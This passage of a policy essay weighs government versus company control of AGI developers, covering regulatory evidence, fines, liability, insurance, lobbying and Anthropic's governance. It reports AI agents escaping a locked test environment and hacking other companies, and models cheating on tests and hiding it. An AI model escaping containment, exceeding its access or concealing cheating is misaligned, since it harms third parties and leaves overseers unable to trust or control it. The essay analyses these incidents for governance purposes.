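*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares companies with public bodies more directly. It covers about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The same rules applied to public and private facilities, and the study adjusts for differences such as size, local poverty and state.

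| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Serious clean air violation in a given year | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year |
| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year |
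| Fine after breaking clean air rules | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |

Konisky and Teodoro explain this by arguing that public bodies find it harder to pay for compliance and that regulators find it harder to penalize them. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public utility may need politicians to approve higher charges. A fine on a public body also takes money from the public that the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can rarely threaten to close it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not realistically shut down the Navy.

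Public bodies can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and Congress then exempted the dam from the law. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

This supports the claim that companies are easier to restrain, but the differences are small. A gap of 0.02 health violations a year is one extra violation per utility every 50 years. Across all types of facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference in compliance could be due to chance. Regulators also took other kinds of formal action slightly less often against public bodies, but those gaps could be due to chance too. And public hospitals may break more rules because they take on harder work with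 less money, which the adjustments might not fully account for.

Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports his view that privatisation can reduce accountability, and that governments could instead give public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply. A government that took over an AGI lab might have to find a new way to restrain it, because fines would mostly move money from one public account to another.

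### Two space shuttles and an airliner

NASA, the American space agency, had no shareholders, but schedule pressure contributed to the loss of two space shuttles and 14 astronauts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the seals. NASA had kept flying, and planned to increase its missions from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990.

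The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that they did this "to accommodate a major customer". The profit motive therefore also played a part, since the company wanted to please a public agency that was in a hurry to launch.

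The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during the launch. The official investigation board found that foam had come off on most earlier flights for which there were pictures, and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. NASA was trying to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and had given managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. After cost overruns on the station, NASA's leaders worried about losing the confidence of the White House and Congress.

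Boeing's managers also had a countdown clock. According to the 2020 report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient plane. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to downplay new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor.

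In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 survey said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that there could be 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

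The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than a second sensor and some pilot training would have. Boeing's shareholders would have been better off with more caution, so the threat of a large loss is not enough to make a company careful if its managers don't believe the loss will happen. Boeing is only one part of the industry, though. American airlines, nearly all of them profit-seeking, went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash.

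These inquiries are weaker evidence than the studies of nursing homes and reactors, because investigators started with a disaster and worked backwards. They looked for schedule pressure and found it, but nobody held an inquiry into rushed launches that went well. The cases show that schedule pressure can lead to disaster in organisations with or without shareholders, but not which kind gives in to it more often.

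### Which side AGI falls on

Profit seems to promote safety better when outsiders can see poor safety before a disaster, and when poor safety quickly costs the owner money. Reactors met both conditions, and nursing homes met neither. The 737 MAX shows why the timing matters. Everyone could see the crashes, but almost nobody outside Boeing could see the flaw beforehand. This pattern comes from a few cases that differ in many other ways, but it is more credible because Hart and colleagues predicted something similar before any of the three studies existed.

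Customers of today's AI products will notice an agent that deletes their files, but they are much less likely to notice one that cheats and hides it. Most of the models that the UK AI Security Institute caught cheating did not admit it.

Most of the dangers specific to AGI resemble those in nursing homes more than those at nuclear plants. Customers can't judge whether a model has goals its makers didn't intend, or whether staff looked hard enough for them, and neither is easy to specify in a contract. A lab can neglect these problems without interrupting its sales, and most of the people at risk are not its customers. American nuclear plants have government inspectors based on site, but no federal law requires the same of frontier labs. Such a law might make AGI more like nuclear power in this respect, provided the inspectors knew what to look for.

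Hart and colleagues also considered what would happen if a government sold its nuclear weapons to a company. The company could threaten to withhold the weapons in an emergency, or even to use them against the country, unless the government paid it. A general could try the same, but the government could dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, which might be too late. If AGI gave its owner that kind of power, this would be a strong argument against leaving a company in full control of it, however well the company had behaved before.

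But the same theory favours companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a great deal there and a government can test whether a weapon meets its requirements. Developing AGI resembles designing weapons, except that nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AGI is safe.

### Small accidents as evidence about catastrophes

Even the reactor study, which is the best evidence for profit here, measured fires and malfunctions rather than meltdowns. If the sales had doubled each reactor's annual chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the chance of 50 sold reactors going ten years without a meltdown would have fallen from 95% to 90%, and nobody could have detected the difference from their record.

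Yet if a meltdown does $200 billion of damage, roughly what Japan's government estimated in 2016 for the Fukushima disaster, doubling the risk of one adds $20 million in expected damage per reactor per year. If new owners saved $2 million per reactor per year by preventing small accidents, the public would still be much worse off, even though every safety measure in the study would have improved.

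Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, and presumes that it rises and falls with the number of smaller events. This is reasonable for malfunctions that could be the first step towards a meltdown, but less so for accidents with different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Precautions against personal injury, such as holding handrails, do not stop a tower from overflowing with fuel, as happened at Texas City.

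The owner's incentives also change with the size of the accident. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island showed an accident could cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public. Even an owner who wanted only money had a strong reason to prevent it. Chernobyl did far more damage beyond the plant than any private company could have paid for. A company's good record of preventing accidents that mostly hurt itself is therefore weak evidence that it would take care to prevent accidents that mostly hurt others.

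A long run of successes can be misleading too. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers commission, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttles had completed 24 flights before the Challenger accident. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the end of the programme.

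Small failures are useful evidence when people treat them as warnings. The damaged seals and the loose foam were early signs of the failures that later killed the crews, but each time a shuttle came home safely, managers worried less about the problem. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Likewise, an AI agent's tampering with its own test scores may be an early sign of something much worse. A lab that trains the agent until testers stop catching it might have fixed the problem or only made it harder to see.

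AI also changes faster than reactors do. A reactor runs on much the same design for decades, so its past performance helps predict its future performance. Labs replace their models every few months, and a more capable model could do things that no earlier model could.

Nuclear regulators once had to work without a record of accidents. A *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of American nuclear regulation, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, set up to both promote and regulate the industry, imagined the worst realistic accident and asked designers to prove that their reactors would withstand it. This approach is sensible for AGI too, because the alternative is to wait for a catastrophe. But the nuclear regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, when a valve stuck open and operators misread what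 was happening.

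## Laws that work through a company's finances, and where they fail

The laws that cover frontier AI mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and they fine companies that don't. Unlike the early nuclear rules, they rarely demand proof of safety in advance. If the "better the devil you know" argument is right, fines are a sensible tool, because they change what is profitable. But the fines have to be large enough to matter to companies that earn more than $1 billion a week.

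### How large the fines are

A fine deters a company that wants only money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. If reporting a worrying test result would cost a lab $50 million in lost contracts, and regulators discover half of all concealed results, the fine has to be more than $100 million.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The table compares the largest fines under each law with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

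| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 3% (about $2 billion) | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.0045% | 23 minutes |

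OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so a $1 million fine is 0.002% of its annual revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.006%. In the example of the concealed test result, the European maximum would be far more than enough, but a $1 million fine would be only a hundredth of what is needed.

The maximum European fine also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $390 million, or 0.8% of its current annual revenue.

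Defenders of the state laws can reply that the fine is not the main penalty. A lab that lies about its safety tests gives future victims evidence against it, and if it is a listed company, its investors may sue too. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which would cost far more than a fine. These are good points, but none of the three laws scales its fines to the size of the danger. In the earlier example, a company saved $20 billion by skipping a safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster. It would have skipped the safeguard even if it had been certain to be fined $2 billion.

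### Strict liability and near misses

Unlike a fixed fine, liability can match the size of the harm. In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, usually by identifying a precaution that a careful company would have taken. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Both activities fall under strict liability, which means people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

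Strict liability suits a technology that its makers understand better than courts do. It would give a lab a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought to require, and to consider whether to build the model at all. But a lab that pays for all the harm it does while other people get many of the benefits may build too little. Strict liability also doesn't help if the harm is more than the lab can pay for, or if it is so severe that no courts are left.

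Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a new AI agent has a 1% chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion, but nobody could collect the damages after it happened. A court could instead charge the company for that risk if its agent escapes and does only the smaller damage. Since that happens 1% of the time, the extra award would have to be $1 billion divided by 1%, or $100 billion. The company would then face the full expected cost of the disaster when it decides whether to release the agent.

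Anthropic could barely pay $100 billion. But if the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The method works best when near misses are much more common than disasters.

Companies could also learn to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. If the lab in the example cut the chance of the smaller accident to 0.1% and did nothing about the larger one, its expected bill for a $100 billion award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, but the world would be in almost as much danger. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the award depend heavily on whether preventing that kind of accident would also make the disaster less likely. An agent escaping its developer's control would then lead to a huge award, while a chatbot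 libelling someone would not.

A jury would still have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert witness says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the award in the example could be $1 trillion or $10 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also argues that such an indirect and noisy signal is unlikely to make companies take more care.

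### Hanson's formula for runaway AI

The economist Robin Hanson's proposal asks less of juries. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it, and in *Foom Liability* Hanson suggests strict liability for harms that resemble the early stages of this. The company would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed minimum and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitoring, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

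Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and the victims lose $9 million. The company owes $10 million if none of the signs contributed, $270 million if three did and about $66 billion if all eight did. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped a locked test environment and also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A court might plausibly have counted three signs, because the AI was an agent, had a wide scope of tasks and was negligently monitored. If the damage was $9 million, OpenAI would then have owed $270 million, or about two days' revenue.

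A commenter on *Foom Liability* objects that nobody can sue after extinction. Hanson answers that for every such disaster there are probably many near misses, such as an AI trying and failing to hide its plans. The OpenAI incident supports him, because the agents did limited damage and people found out. But a more capable AI might hide its plans until it no longer needed to, and then all the warnings would have to come from weaker models.

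### Compulsory insurance

A reply to Hanson, also posted as *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious labs to buy insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's plan was close to a total ban on AGI, but came to prefer it to a pause, arguing that insurers would have a better reason than politicians to study the risk. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's version, in which the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

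If an insurer thought a lab had a 5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, it would charge at least $5 billion a year. If the lab could persuade the insurer that the chance was 0.5%, the premium could fall to about $500 million. The lab would save about $4.5 billion a year by being safer, or by seeming safer to an insurer that didn't inspect it properly.

Insurers may not want to cover AI labs. A $100 billion payout would be about as large as all the insured losses from Hurricane Katrina in today's money, but it would cover only 1% of a $10 trillion disaster. American nuclear power, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes as a precedent for AI, has a partial solution. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every other owner must contribute. This makes about $16 billion available and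 gives owners a reason to worry about each other's safety. A similar scheme might work well among a handful of AI labs, which understand each other's models better than any insurer does.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover what private insurers can't and charge each lab a fee based on its risk. A lab with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pay $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would halve the fee. A lab with a 1% chance would owe $100 billion a year, more than any lab earns, so it would have to become safer or close. This largely solves the judgment-proof problem, because the lab pays before any disaster and needs only enough money to cover the expected harm. But a government office would have to set the fee, and every lab would want it set low.

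### Rules that don't depend on greed

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers liability because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to three other analysts who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil's case is strong if developers seek profit and have enough money to pay. It is much weaker for a founder who would rather go bankrupt than lose the race, or for a government, since fines influence public bodies less than companies.

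Licences, inspectors, limits on computing power and protection for whistleblowers can work whatever the developer's motive. Licensing requires a developer to show that its model is safe before training or releasing it, so the public doesn't have to wait for harm and then sue. Someone who believes that AI should replace humanity might willingly pay a fine, but still couldn't train a model without chips. But licensing depends on someone deciding what counts as safe, and no reliable test exists yet.

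A limit on computing avoids some of that difficulty, because officials can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's intentions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, therefore prefers capping the computing that labs use for AI research to blocking models when their safeguards fall behind. But a cap slows careful and careless research alike, and it restricts labs less as researchers learn to do more with each chip.

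Inspectors inside a lab can look for things that the lab has no reason to report. They need the same access to documents and systems that employees have, and enough independence to use it. Boeing's safety checkers worked for Boeing, and many felt pressure from their managers.

Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and somewhere to take their evidence. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. Whistleblowers may matter even more in a government project, which has no investors or customers to ask questions. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a defector revealed it.

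A government can exempt its own AGI project from a domestic licence, so rules for states have to come partly from outside the project. A legislature can withhold money, courts can enforce limits that officials would rather ignore, and other countries can demand inspections as part of a treaty. Large data centres are easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax because they use as much electricity as a city.

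### The American framework for access to models

The United States government has already stopped a company from offering its best models, though no law required a licence for them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute.

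Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July and reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was hardly voluntary. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry,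 reached nearly the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

These events support part of the third premise, that society's tools for restraining companies have been tested. Anthropic obeyed even though it lost its best products within days. An ideologue might have published the models' weights (the numbers that let anyone run them), and a foreign army would have ignored the Commerce Department.

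But the argument also depends on the regulator basing its decisions on how dangerous a model is. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who calls the system arbitrary and suspects that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use secret standards to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. If companies think approval depends on pleasing the president, they will spend money on that, which may not make their models safer.

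On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' earlier promises to pause suggest that such commitments will weaken once they become expensive, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

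### Why AI companies asked for limits in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down, which costs a lab much less than actually slowing down. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names on the statement, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

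Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing in September that companies must improve their models more slowly and that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. On 30 November, he proposed a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Labs would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause.

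OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove their safeguards work before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

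The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks had asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

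Competition is one reason a lab might want a law to force a slowdown it wouldn't make alone. Suppose a lab would lose $10 billion in sales to its rival if it slowed down alone, but only $1 billion if both slowed down. If the extra safety were worth $3 billion to its owners, even a completely selfish lab would refuse to slow down alone but sincerely want a law that made everyone do it. An agreement between the labs to slow down might break competition law.

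This doesn't explain why a worried lab can't do more on its own, and Anthropic's own steps have been modest. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

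According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the plan, which made the company worth roughly $130 billion more. A single morning's trading in such a volatile stock proves little, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the plan to cost them much.

Sacks's charge is easiest to judge part by part, because a company protecting its position can be expected to want rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it.

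| Part of Amodei's plan | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Rivals, since Anthropic already has them |
| Compulsory outside testing | Small developers, if a test costs everyone about the same |
| A wait before using much stronger models for research | Whichever lab is ahead |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese developers and American chipmakers |
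| Keeping lawsuits as well as regulation | The largest companies, which have the most to lose |

The first two and the chip controls fit Sacks's account. The waiting period fits it less well, because Anthropic has one of the strongest models. A company seeking protection also doesn't usually ask to remain open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. But Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. This negligence rule is much cheaper for Anthropic than Weil's strict liability.

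Sacks has a stronger case on an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and so "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold does catch smaller companies over time. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. AEI, a free-market think tank, similarly warns that licensing can become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents".

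SB 53 avoids much of this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. One test of the labs' motives is whether they accept a similar exemption for small companies. Sacks's motives deserve the same scrutiny, since venture capitalists profit from start-ups that would rather not pay for compliance.

The two accounts of the labs' motives are compatible, since a lab can fear the race and still prefer the version of a rule that hurts its rivals most. If the labs are trapped in the race, a law that binds all of them would help even if every one of them is greedy. But if they are also protecting themselves, someone other than the labs should write the law's details.

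The labs' warnings can also cost them money. On 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity. A lawyer who cared only about the company's money would have told those leaders to say less. Their willingness to speak anyway is some evidence that they mean what they say, though few of them can have expected this lawsuit when they began. If it succeeds, other executives may avoid giving such warnings.

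### Lobbying

Lobbying is the main threat to the premise that society can restrain profit-seekers, because the motive that makes a company respond to a penalty also makes it fight the penalty. Companies have the most reason to fight penalties that are large enough to work. Suppose a law would cost the industry $2 billion a year. Spending $125 million against it pays for itself within a year if it makes the law 6.25 percentage points less likely to pass. A law that costs companies $2 million isn't worth that kind of campaign.

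New York's legislature, for example, passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign cut both figures by at least 90%. The final federal order was also weaker than an earlier draft, giving the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90. A consultant cited by PPC Land attributes the delay in signing it to pressure from the industry, including from Sacks. Trump, quoted by Fortune (2026), said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Both explanations may be true, since companies often lobby politicians with arguments the politicians already believe.

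Companies can also try to influence who regulates them. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Brockman's support for Leading the Future makes it harder to take his later call for limits at face value, although he could consistently oppose state laws while wanting an agreement among labs.

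Mission-driven companies lobby too, and governments can change the law for their own projects. But lobbying weakens the case for profit-seekers more, because that case depends on regulators restraining them. In the earlier worked example, the predictable but greedy developer was the safer choice only if the regulator imposed at least 39% of the right safeguard. If the developer's lobbying cut that to 25%, it would be the more dangerous choice.

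Industry lobbying sometimes fails. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, and California passed SB 53 two months later. The Congress elected in November 2026 may be tougher on the industry. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, reports an appetite for heavy regulation among its members, but expects that any bill will have to survive a veto by Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the industry could then block a bill with the support of just over a third of either one.

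Some tools are harder to lobby against than others. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, so legislators don't have to fight to raise it every few years. Jurors are difficult to lobby because they hear only one case, though companies can ask legislators to cap what juries award. And when states, Congress and the European Union all have their own rules, a company has to lobby successfully against all of them to escape regulation. A federal law that overrides the states would therefore be very valuable to the industry, which is why Amodei's opposition to a broad one is some of the better evidence that his plan is more than self-protection.

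## Who should own and control an AGI developer

Laws restrain an AGI developer, but the people inside it usually decide first what it does. Suppose a lab's engineers want a new model to start running the lab's research, and the safety staff suspect that the model is hiding something. At an ordinary company, the chief executive would decide, and directors who disagreed could dismiss the chief executive. In a government project, the decision might reach the president, and in an international one, it might go to a council of states. The safety of each design depends largely on who can block such a decision, and on what they know and want.

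People who distrust the profit motive but need investors' money have mostly tried to let investors keep some of the profit while giving someone else the power to veto decisions.

### What a public benefit duty does in court

Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group, sue if they think its directors have ignored the public benefit. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. A safety charity could buy that many just to be able to sue, whereas a SpaceX shareholder needs about $54 billion of stock to bring a claim.

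Winning is much harder. Directors have met their duty if they were well informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a decision that someone of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A court would probably uphold either a six-month delay for more safety tests or a decision to skip the delay. The duty therefore protects cautious directors from angry investors but does less to protect the public from careless directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise describes the duty as giving the board latitude.

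A public benefit corporation can also drop the duty by becoming an ordinary corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed this with the approval of the board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless the company's charter requires more.

### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that before the share offering, holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. A general shareholder vote now fills all three seats, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of that vote. Outside investors therefore lost the only seat they had controlled, while the trust kept its majority.

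The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner notes that they must tell the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee under an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She therefore learns about prospective trustees before they are appointed, but the notice requirement does not let her block them.

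Trustees can't order Anthropic to stop training a model. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also block major decisions, but under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed when it was seeking investors in October. Without those rules, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust would need a day or several months to stop something.

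The trustees would not profit from a launch, but they may not recognise a dangerous one. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees could probably spot a dishonest chief executive but would need Anthropic's own staff to tell them about a deceptive model.

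*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, describes how a large majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, final control rests with people who have much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares. They are also the people most likely to know that a model is dangerous.

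The balance will shift as the founders leave. Once their special share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This would slow anyone trying to take over the board, whether they wanted more profit or more caution.

Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that only three companies have ever put guardians of a mission above investors in a for-profit business. The oldest of the three is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee over the board's objections, and sales continued. The board sued, and the two sides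 settled.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the Ben & Jerry's case to examine OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's board was responsible for the mission, but Unilever controlled the contracts and the money. Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position because the directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive. But they could still have to back down, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, if most of the staff threatened to leave.

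Running out of money is a less immediate threat. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company already had $131 billion, and Zinner reports that its public offering and a private share sale raised about $117 billion more after costs. Anthropic could therefore pay those bills for a year even if it had no sales. Although going public exposed its directors to impatient shareholders, it also gave them enough money for a long pause.

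### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

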